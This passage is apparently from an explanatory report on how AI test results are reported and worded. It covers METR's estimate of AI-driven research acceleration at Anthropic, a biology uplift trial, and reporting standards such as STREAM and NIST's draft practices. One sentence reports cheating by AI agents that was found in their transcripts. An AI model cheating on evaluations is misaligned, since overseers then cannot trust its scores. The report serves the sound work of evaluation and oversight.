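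Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July, so Anthropic's conclusion may have been right. But it erred by leaving out of the public version how close the result was and how easily it could be wrong.

METR also made its own estimate, for October. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they compare the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) collects the main figures:

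| Estimate | Acceleration | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index, other analysis choices | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 | |

Every range in the table includes 2, so these figures can't support a confident claim that Anthropic was on either side of the threshold. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty in the models' scores, but not in the choice of which models to include. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier results were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the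 acceleration in October.

Anthropic's staff gave a much larger number. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This doesn't mean that the company's models improve 12 times faster, since researchers still have to wait for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how the two figures could fit together. Suppose that research labour L and computing power for experiments C matter equally:

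rate of discovery ∝ √(L × C)

With C fixed, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra estimates that discoveries have to come two to three times as fast for overall progress to double, because progress also depends on computing power for training, whose growth has not sped up. That would require 4 to 9 times as much labour, and perhaps 10 times by now, because the easiest ideas have already been found. The formula is a rough simplification and the polls are loose evidence, so their agreement doesn't confirm either.

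Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Four days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its expectations for future models and the general pace of its progress, not on how its current models had performed. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

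A threshold that can be met by an expected acceleration can give earlier warning than benchmark trends, which reveal an acceleration only after it has happened. Anthropic admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't name the future models or give the size and date of the expected acceleration.

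### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

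*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains.

Both statements can be true, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster than before. Suppose good ideas have become harder to find, and without AI the pace would have fallen to 70% of its old level. If AI brings it back to 100%, AI is responsible for 30% of current progress even though the pace has not changed. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant faster releases, or work done after the October figures.

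The accounts are harder to reconcile for Argon. If Kavukcuoglu's "recent gains" include Argon's above-trend score, either the October explanation left out a major cause or the November one exaggerated it. The accounts differ as incentives would suggest, since the cautious one came in a discussion of risk and the more impressive one in an interview, but two statements are too few to establish a pattern. Google DeepMind could resolve this by stating which models and dates each account covers, and how much slower it thinks progress would have been without AI.

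### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Some dangers depend on what a person can do with a model's help, which a test of the model alone can't measure. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in a laboratory between June and August 2025. They gave 77 novices access to language models and had 76 others rely on the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that together modelled reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from its genetic material, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed the core set.

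Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This 1.4-point difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.76). A Wilson-type 95% interval calculated from these counts runs from about 10 points worse with AI to about 7 points better. A gain of 7 points would roughly double the internet group's success rate.

The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect. If mid-2025 models had enabled half of all novices to finish the work, Hong and colleagues would almost certainly have seen it. But a trial of this size could easily miss a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. They would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that.

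Hong and colleagues' other results suggest that the models may have helped a little. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, and the largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% (p = 0.059). Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is only suggestive, because they ran the analysis after seeing the data and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

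"No significant difference" is thus an accurate description of the main result, but "AI does not help novices in the laboratory" would be an underclaim. Trained biologists might also benefit in ways that beginners can't, and by December 2026 the models in the trial were well over a year old. A developer that cited the trial as evidence about a new model would have to argue that the result would have been the same with a better model or more practised users.

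### When "not ruled out" becomes "can"

Strict standards for claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability can lead to the opposite error of assuming that it has the capability. No finite set of tests can prove that a model will never succeed, since even a long run of failures is consistent with a low success rate. If evaluators assumed that a model had every capability they hadn't ruled out, they would have to call almost every model dangerous. Warnings would then no longer distinguish models that can do harm from poorly tested ones, and people would have good reason to ignore them.

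METR avoids this by judging the argument for a claim separately from the claim itself. It found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate, and said that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. But by then it also had results from its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field, so METR agreed that the risk was very low. The lack of public reports is useful evidence only if somebody would probably have noticed and reported a success, which is more likely for a widely used model than for one used only inside a company.

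METR also distinguishes between crossing a threshold and being in danger. It describes Anthropic's research threshold as an early warning, so it could call the July risk low without contradicting its view that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. In its October assessment, METR made the clearly limited claim that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. It added that Anthropic's researchers had seen signs that this could change soon.

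People can easily drop such limits when they repeat a claim. Cotra writes in a subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". Someone who left out that condition would be presenting a possibility as a prediction.

### Checking a report when the evidence is secret

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. A biology report that described exactly where a model's advice had helped most could help someone make a weapon. Publishing test questions lets them leak into training data, and publishing a method for getting past safeguards invites people to use it. A developer can still disclose its threshold, the number of attempts, the test date and the range of uncertainty without creating these risks.

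In METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help rival developers move faster. That reason combines safety with commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This reliance matters more because, by METR's account, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

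An outside reviewer with access to the private material can still find errors that the public can't. METR used such access to calculate the figure of 1.97. In its review of the February report, it also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative answer. For GPT-5, METR had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions meant to reveal whether the test results could be misleading. This check depends on the developer's honesty, but a specific false answer is easier to expose later than a vague reassurance.

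Readers can judge a review better if they know its terms. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

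Anthropic had more control over an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could have blocked publication, but say that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. A developer's right of veto matters even for reviews that are published, because the public may never hear about the ones it blocked.

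Developers can also leave out evidence without a visible redaction to alert readers that something is missing. The February report contained no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR did not examine whether leaving this material out was justified.

Mowshowitz accepts the November redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Officials could then check the redacted evidence without publishing it, though they would need technical staff to interpret it and rules to prevent leaks to competitors.

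## Reporting standards and how far published reports meet them

Readers can check a claim about a model only if its author discloses how they got the result. In 2019 Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document stating a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes model cards as the most widely adopted format of this kind. People now use "model card" and "system card" for much the same document. But each developer decides which tests to include and how much to disclose about them.

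In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) objected to publishing only total scores and asked for results broken down by type of problem, along with the result on every item. A reader who sees only a score of 83 out of 100, for example, can't tell that 12 of the 17 errors were in organic chemistry. With item-level results, outsiders can also remove faulty questions and recalculate the score, or compare two models question by question.

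### STREAM and its 28 criteria

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, is the most detailed of the current proposals. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers, from organisations including METR, GovAI and SecureBio, revised it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

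| Category | Criteria | What the author must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat in question, which scores would count for or against the capability, an example item with an answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of items, who wrote the answer key, who or what marked the answers, how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Exact model version, active safeguards, prompts and other techniques |
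| Performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human comparison group were and how they did, or why there was none and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusions and the evidence for them, what would have changed them, expected near-term performance, time allowed for review before release, notable disagreements |

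Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives. For example, three apply when people mark the answers, and three others apply when a model does. At most 23 can therefore apply to one evaluation.

A report earns 1 point for each criterion it satisfies and 0.5 for each it partly satisfies. One criterion covers how to interpret test scores. A report earns half a point on it for stating whether a score on the test could be strong evidence for or against a capability. For the full point, it must also give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, justify them, and disclose whether the evaluators set them before or after the test.

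McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The questions are multiple-choice, and answering them is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A model that scores below 60% therefore probably lacks expert-level skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence of that skill and calls for further testing. An author who explains in advance how scores will be interpreted can't later present a high score as harmless or a modest one as proof of danger.

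McCaslin and colleagues give credit only for information in the developer's own report, because they want readers to find the evidence in one place. If a benchmark's original paper gives human scores but the developer leaves them out, the developer gets no credit for them.

STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a report on a badly flawed test can get full marks if it gives readers enough detail to find the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the points to judge whether a model is safe.

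### NIST's draft practices

NIST's AI 800-2, released as a draft in January 2026, applies to automated benchmarks in general. It is voluntary and written mainly for technical staff who run evaluations. Its final part, on analysis and reporting, contains three practices, which Princeton University researchers describe in their comments on the draft.

Practice 3.1, on statistical analysis, separates variation in a model's answers from variation due to the choice of questions, a distinction that NIST's later AI 800-3 develops in detail. The practice also warns that the analysis may not account for the effects of factors such as prompt format. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers the US government, the draft asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors.

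Practice 3.2, on sharing details and data, requires evaluators only to "consider" reporting item-level results alongside totals, which is weaker than what Burnell and colleagues requested. It also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Transcripts let outsiders look for the cheating that Hamin and Edelman found in agents' work, which a table of scores can't reveal.

Practice 3.3 is to qualify claims so that they don't generalise beyond what the test supports. It addresses overclaiming most directly, because an evaluator could follow the other two practices perfectly and still claim that a model with 83 correct answers reasons like a scientist.

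NIST accepted comments on its January draft of AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026 and does not seem to have published a final version since. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the draft. NIST's website listed no final version among its announcements in early December, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the January draft. A final version could appear under a different number, because NIST may have changed its numbering. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) presents a new draft, numbered SP 2400-801, which is open for comments until 22 February 2027. It covers uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people do a task, as the trial with 153 novices did.

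### Canada's list, preregistration and the EU Code

The list from ISED is short enough to apply to the 83 out of 100 in a few sentences. The developer would have to state:

- the purpose of the test and the uses of the model it is meant to inform;
- how it chose the questions and marked the answers;
- the model version, settings and prompts;
- the limits of the result, including the interval of 74% to 89%;
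- any conflict of interest, in this case that it tested its own model.

ISED also asks evaluators to report when the questions were written and whether any answers depend on time or place. For instance, the answer to a question about the current prime minister of Canada may change before the test is run. If a second model marks the answers, the evaluator should give that model's version and prompt and explain how far people checked its marking.

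The list does not explicitly require developers to show that the model had a fair chance to succeed. A developer could describe a poor prompt accurately, report a low score with a proper interval, and meet every item. Expert readers might notice that the prompt was poor, but most readers would not.

PREP-Eval, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2025), combines reporting with preregistration. To preregister a study, an evaluator makes a dated record of its questions, methods and planned analysis before seeing the results. This makes it harder to drop a benchmark with embarrassing results, pick the best of 20 prompts or move a threshold to just above the model's score. It also constrains critics, because someone who has registered 100 chemistry questions can't publish only the 12 that the model got wrong.

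Preregistration works only if the evaluator doesn't already know the results. A developer can run a test privately, see that the model does well, and then register a plan to run it. An outside evaluator who gets access to the model only after registering can more easily show that this didn't happen. Evaluators also find legitimate reasons to change their plans, such as a broken grader, and they can do so as long as they disclose the change and explain it.

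Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply with the AI Act. The International Network notes that an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate three properties. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the model did rather than a fault in the test. External validity means that the result carries over to real-world conditions. Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the evaluation gets a similar result.

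These are requirements for the evaluation itself. A coding benchmark that rejects correct solutions lacks internal validity, but it could still get full marks under STREAM if its developer described it thoroughly. However, validity is much harder to check than whether a report gives the number of questions, because an assessor needs expertise and often access to the model or the test.

### Which error each proposal guards against

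| Proposal | Safeguards against overclaiming | Safeguards against underclaiming | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Uncertainty, number of runs, description of the human comparison group | Elicitation methods, active safeguards, scores that would rule a capability out | Both |
| NIST's AI 800-2 draft | Uncertainty, claims that do not overgeneralise | Adjusting the test to find a model's best performance when that is the aim | Both |
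| ISED's list | Intended use, confidence intervals, limits, conflicts of interest | Model version and settings | Mainly overclaiming |
| PREP-Eval | A plan made before the developer sees a success | A plan made before the critic sees a failure | Both |
| EU Code of Practice | Evidence that a success carries over to real use | Evidence that a fault in the test did not cause a failure | Both |

Most disclosures help readers spot both overclaiming and underclaiming. Details of elicitation, for example, matter most when the claim is that a model can't do something, but they also help readers notice when a developer has tuned its own model and left a rival on default settings.

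The proposals agree on the basics, partly because they have common origins. The International Network built its guidance on NIST's draft, and ISED describes its own list as consistent with both. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) also describes the Network's preliminary consensus as reflecting many of NIST's own efforts, including the draft. This agreement should make the documents easier to use together, but it isn't independent evidence that their recommendations are the right ones.

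All five proposals are for people who run or report an evaluation, and none covers how later writers use the result. Many of the underclaims Bowman collected came from researchers who later cited a test without saying that it was old or deliberately difficult. Bowman's three-part rule for describing failures does cover these writers, and it is the only rule aimed solely at underclaiming.

### Three developers' reports compared with STREAM

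In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (October 2025) compared three developers' reports with the STREAM criteria. The reports, published between April and June 2025, covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most evaluations, two of the researchers applied the criteria separately, then all three discussed the judgements and settled disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. They also sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections.

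For eight of the 23 criteria, at least one report satisfied the criterion fully, and for another eight, at least one satisfied it partly. No developer satisfied all 16, even partly, for a single evaluation. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The developers could therefore improve considerably by copying one another. For example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no intervals.

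None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria, even in part. They gave no example questions from the benchmarks, no full account of elicitation, and no statement of which specific results would have changed their conclusions. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability depends heavily on these details.

Reed and colleagues use the virology test, in which models look for problems in laboratory procedures, to show how an omission can hide progress. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to select every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have reached its ceiling and so been unable to detect an improvement. OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio had not yet published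 its recommended method, so OpenAI did not deliberately depart from it. But someone who saw only the two 59% scores would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this dangerous skill.

The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores, which showed that the model outperformed experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. These scores make the results much easier to interpret, but the comparison on the virology test is unfair to the experts, who took the harder version with several correct answers while Gemini took the easier one. STREAM's criteria would require a developer to point out such a difference.

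In the Claude report, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but included no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. One question with the dangerous details removed would have helped, with little risk of contamination.

All three researchers who made the assessment had helped write STREAM, and they accept that others might score some criteria differently even with the same instructions. They deliberately chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time, while some other companies had published nothing comparable about their leading models. The results therefore probably make the industry's reporting in spring 2025 look better than it was. They also can't show whether STREAM has changed anything, because all three reports came out before it. Reed and colleagues had the impression that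 reports were becoming more detailed over time, but they did not measure this.

### An audit of 102,000 results

The largest audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), collects much less information about each result. Its public website combines published scores, benchmark descriptions and basic facts about models. The researchers reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people who run evaluations or use the results. Their software gathers existing records and flags missing information without requiring anyone to fill in another form.

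The collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Its main findings use different units:

| Finding | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 96.5% lack a basic setting | 48,698 of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a particular measure |
| 10.7% of documentation present | Median share of 28 fields filled in, across 635 benchmarks |
| 98.2% come from one party | Share of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark |
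| 51.9% of repeated results disagree | 94 of 181 groups of scores from more than one organisation |

For the 96.5% figure, the software checks each record for the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, and the maximum number of tokens. For tests of agents, it also checks for the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. A record counts as incomplete if any required setting is missing. The token limit was missing from 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. Every result for agents lacked both the plan and the limits.

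These are gaps in the records that the software collected. An evaluator may have disclosed a missing setting in a paper or a footnote. Reuel and colleagues think any platform that used the same sources would have the same gaps, which is plausible, but we still don't know what other sources contain. Even when the settings are available elsewhere, readers have to gather them from several places, which is why McCaslin and colleagues insist on a single document.

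A score can be right even if its report omits a setting, and some developers don't let outside users choose the temperature at all. Reporting both settings also isn't enough to make a result reproducible. That can depend on details the software doesn't check for, such as the hardware or the random seed, a number that lets someone repeat the same random choices. In the 96.5% figure, a little-known model's result on a public leaderboard counts as much as the headline result of a major launch.

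Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and someone else. On average, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' records. This suggests that developers disclose less, but the source of the records may explain part of the gap. Some records come from evaluation software that can log settings automatically, while a table in a launch announcement usually contains only scores.

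The figure for documentation needs even more caution. The median of 10.7% means that three of the 28 fields were filled in, but Reuel and colleagues had matching benchmark descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Many of the fields come from those descriptions, so the other 424 benchmarks were bound to score low. The median benchmark is probably one of these, since they make up two-thirds of the total. Its low score may mean that the software had no description to draw on, even if the benchmark's makers had published one. One of the fields that are always empty, on whether a benchmark is still in use, accepts only information that developers volunteer to the new website.

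The 98.2% is the share of results reported by only one party, which can be either the developer or an independent evaluator. It shows that second measurements are rare, but not that independent measurements are. Even among benchmarks for agents, where developers were most often the only source, they were the only source for just 15.1% of results, compared with 0.8% among safety benchmarks.

Second measurements often disagree with the first, but how often depends on the unit counted. Of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one source, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold. Scores disagreed in 51.9% of the 181 groups in which different organisations had reported the same measure. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for results that nobody has repeated, because organisations may choose to retest the models or benchmarks they find surprising.

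The threshold also doesn't account for chance. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and two organisations test it under identical conditions. Their scores will differ by more than five points about 40% of the time. Different prompts, tools and budgets can produce much larger gaps, as in the three published scores for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0. The disagreements are a good reason to publish the settings, because nobody can work out why two scores differ without knowing the settings. They are not evidence that developers inflate their scores, and Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond found no significant inflation.

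### Objections to standard forms

Reporting takes time, and companies often prepare their reports under pressure to release a model. McCaslin and colleagues reply that many of their criteria need only a few sentences about work the evaluators have already done, and that a template might even save time. They wrote sample answers to check this. For instance, if nobody has compared an automated grader with human graders, the report can get full marks by briefly explaining why. Reuel and colleagues are more sceptical of forms because evaluators have rarely adopted documentation that they must fill in by hand. They prefer to collect the information automatically, though software can't recover a setting that nobody recorded.

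Running more tests costs much more than describing them. In their comments on NIST's draft, researchers at Princeton University argue that evaluators should run each task several times and test with reworded instructions and faulty tools. They would make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The International Network points out that independent evaluators often have limited resources, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation are good practice.

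The number of runs needed depends on whether the claim is that a model can do something or that it does so reliably. In both cases, the report should give the number of runs, which takes no extra work.

The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to state whether a person will check the agent's work. They say averages can hide how serious errors are, since returning an answer in the wrong format counts the same as deleting a company's database. They therefore ask evaluators to report worst outcomes as well as averages, and to release transcripts. In transcripts from simulated customer service, they found that the most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final scores alone would not have revealed. This is a strong argument for releasing transcripts. Their case for reporting a separate score for each aspect of reliability is weaker, because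 those scores come from their own framework, which they call preliminary and have tried on only a few benchmarks.

Authors may also comply with a standard without telling readers anything useful. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. They ask about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether a report describes how the test was developed. This makes empty answers easier to spot, but it can't ensure that the answers are true.

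A points system also creates a problem if companies compete on their totals. STREAM gives the same credit for stating the number of questions as for stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion, so a developer could raise its total by adding the easy details and leaving out the revealing ones. Similarly, a developer can clear the basic warning in Evaluation Cards on an ordinary benchmark by publishing just two settings. Reuel and colleagues avoid overall grades and pass marks, and ISED warns that rigid formats may encourage gaming or hold back new methods. Publishing the verdict on each criterion, as Reed and colleagues did, allows a useful comparison without a single total.

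Standards must also allow for evidence that is too dangerous to publish. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer who has to fix the problem. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details without losing points if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party makes a statement about them in the report. Readers then have to trust the reviewer's judgement, as with METR's redacted review of Anthropic.

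Contamination also limits disclosure. ISED thinks evaluators may have to withhold most of a test, because developers could use the published questions to generate similar training material. Evaluators can still publish the item-level results that Burnell and colleagues call for, by reporting whether a model got each numbered item right without publishing the item. Outsiders could then compare models question by question and see which subjects the models did badly on. They couldn't check whether the questions or the answer key were sound, so somebody independent would have to do that in private.

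The hardest problem for any reporting standard is that a complete report can accompany a misleading headline. Microsoft could have documented every detail of DeBERTa's test and still presented the score as progress towards general AI. NIST's practice on qualified claims and STREAM's criteria on interpretation come closest to addressing this, but they apply to evaluation reports, and many people see only the launch announcement or a social media post. The International Network's guidance does not cover the interpretation of results.

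Reuel and colleagues offer a partial remedy by placing plain-language warnings next to the scores. By default, their website shows a summary for non-specialists, which might include a warning that nobody documented how a model was prompted. People who see the score elsewhere don't get these warnings.

Better reporting can at least make a misleading headline easier to expose. If a rule like STREAM's criterion on human comparison groups had applied to GPT-4's bar exam result, OpenAI would have had to describe the test takers it compared GPT-4 with to get "top 10%", and reporters could have questioned the percentile on launch day.

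## How to word a result so that its scope survives

Many people learn of a test result from one sentence in a headline, abstract or post, so that sentence should state the result's scope, conditions and uncertainty. NIST's draft practices advise organisations to make such qualified claims, according to ExecutiveGov.

### The parts of a qualified claim

A full claim has six parts. The example is the model that answered 83 of 100 questions, here called Model A.

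| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version and date | Model A 2.1, tested in November 2026 |
| Task | 100 four-option questions in graduate biology, physics and chemistry |
| Conditions | One run, no tools |
| Result with uncertainty | 83 correct, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89% for similar questions |
| Comparison | Guessing would yield about 25 |
| Widest conclusion the author defends | It answers most multiple-choice questions of this kind correctly |

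A product name doesn't identify a model version. Gringras and Salahshoor classed 810 papers from 2025 as testing nothing newer than GPT-3.5, but only 174 of them named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others gave only the name "ChatGPT", so the researchers had to assume a version. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) also calls for reporting the language of the test, because a result in English may not hold in another language.

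If the author doesn't state the widest conclusion that the results support, readers will supply their own, and some will decide that the model reasons like a scientist. The author should also choose a conclusion that further tests could refute. For example, if Model A got only 40 of the next 100 similar questions right, its developer would have to withdraw the conclusion in the table.

Authors with little space can start with the three core items of the 13-item checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor propose: the exact model version, the level of capability the claim is about, and whether the model's reasoning mode was on. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that these take about two sentences.

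### Four results, each worded three ways

The first result is the 83 out of 100.

- **Inflated:** "Model A reasons like a scientist."
- **Deflated:** "Model A still gets graduate science wrong."
- **Defensible:** "In November 2026, Model A 2.1 answered 83 of 100 four-option graduate science questions correctly, in one run without tools. It would probably get between 74% and 89% of similar questions right."

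The inflated version claims an ability that nobody tested instead of reporting results on the questions. The deflated version is true of 17 questions, but most readers would think it described all of the questions. The defensible version is also stronger than a vague one such as "Model A shows promise in science", which could describe a model that scored 60, because the interval rules out a score that low on similar questions.

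For the second result, suppose Model A and another model, Model B, take the same 1,000-question test. Model A gets 830 right and Model B gets 870.

- **Inflated:** "Model B is the smarter model."
- **Deflated:** "The two models are practically tied."
- **Defensible:** "On the same 1,000 questions with the same settings, Model B answered 870 correctly and Model A 830, a lead of 4 points (95% interval: 2 to 6). Model B is better at questions of this kind."

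Calling Model B "smarter" implies that it is also better at writing, planning and everything else the test left out. Calling the models "practically tied" ignores the interval, which excludes a tie. The defensible wording is therefore that Model B "is better", not that it "may have a slight edge". Model B's developer might prefer to say that it makes 24% fewer errors. That is accurate (130 against 170), but it sounds like a bigger lead than 4 points. Giving both totals lets readers work out either figure.

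The third result is a failure. Suppose 20 of the original 100 questions were in organic chemistry and Model A got 12 of them wrong.

- **Inflated:** "Model A has a few gaps in chemistry."
- **Deflated:** "AI cannot do chemistry."
- **Defensible:** "Model A 2.1 answered 8 of 20 organic chemistry questions correctly, compared with 75 of the other 80. Without tools, organic chemistry was its clear weak point on this test."

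"A few gaps" hides that the model got most of these questions wrong. "AI cannot do chemistry" generalizes from one model's errors in one branch of chemistry to all models and all of chemistry. The defensible version is more damaging to Model A than "mixed results in chemistry" because it shows where the model is weak and by how much.

Twenty questions are better evidence of a difference between subjects than of an exact rate. The 95% interval for organic chemistry runs from 22% to 61%, which includes the 25% expected from guessing, so the author can't tell whether the model knows any organic chemistry. But the gap between 40% and 94% is far too large to be due to chance. If the author singled out organic chemistry only after seeing the results, they should say so when stating the claim, and testing the model on new questions would be a good check.

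The fourth result is a trend. Suppose three versions of Model A, tested in November 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, scored 61, 73 and 83.

- **Inflated:** "AI will master graduate science within a year."
- **Deflated:** "Progress in AI is slowing down."
- **Defensible:** "Three versions of Model A, tested six months apart on the same 100 unpublished questions with the same settings, answered 61, 73 and 83 correctly. The model improved substantially over the year, but three scores cannot show whether the pace is changing."

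The inflated version extends a line through three results and treats a perfect score as mastery of the subject. The deflated version relies on the second gain (10 points) being smaller than the first (12 points). Error counts give the opposite impression, because they fell by 31%, from 39 to 27, and then by 37%, to 17. Chance could easily account for either pattern. The 22-point gain over the whole year is much more certain, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 34 points even if the author treats the tests as separate samples. The word "unpublished" matters because the later versions could have trained on published questions.

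### Six terms that need evidence

Readers may not take "can" as a cautious word, even though authors sometimes use it as one. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019), which reports a trial, classed "drinking wine can increase cancer risk" with "drinking wine increases cancer risk" as a strong claim, because earlier research had shown which phrases readers treat as equivalent. It classed "may increase" as cautious. One genuine success by a language model justifies "can" only if the word means "at least sometimes", so if readers might rely on the model, the author should give the rate, as in "planned a workable synthesis in 3 of 20 attempts".

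"Cannot" needs much more evidence, because the author has to rule out the test conditions as the cause of the failure. Some claims meet this standard. For example, a model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot write out every move for a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi. In most other cases, the evidence supports only "did not, in 20 attempts". Gringras and Salahshoor give a hypothetical example in which a study tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search. Its abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it. Naming the model and its settings in the abstract would have made the newspaper's mistake less likely.

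"Solves" suggests a correct answer every time. For a benchmark, the author should give the share of tasks solved and the number of attempts. Before the author claims that a model solved a single problem, somebody must have checked the solution, and a claim to have solved an open problem also requires a search for earlier solutions. If a computer has checked a proof line by line, the author can write "proved" without a hedge.

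An author who writes that a model "understands" something would have to define understanding, then show that the model succeeds on varied tests in ways that shortcuts can't explain. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* quotes AI scholars who object to inferring expert-level mathematical reasoning from correct answers to olympiad problems, because such reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability. Proofs of famous conjectures are much better evidence of expert ability than olympiad scores, and an author who has such evidence should cite it. For most results, it is better to name the task than to write "understands", as in "answers questions about a contract it has just read".

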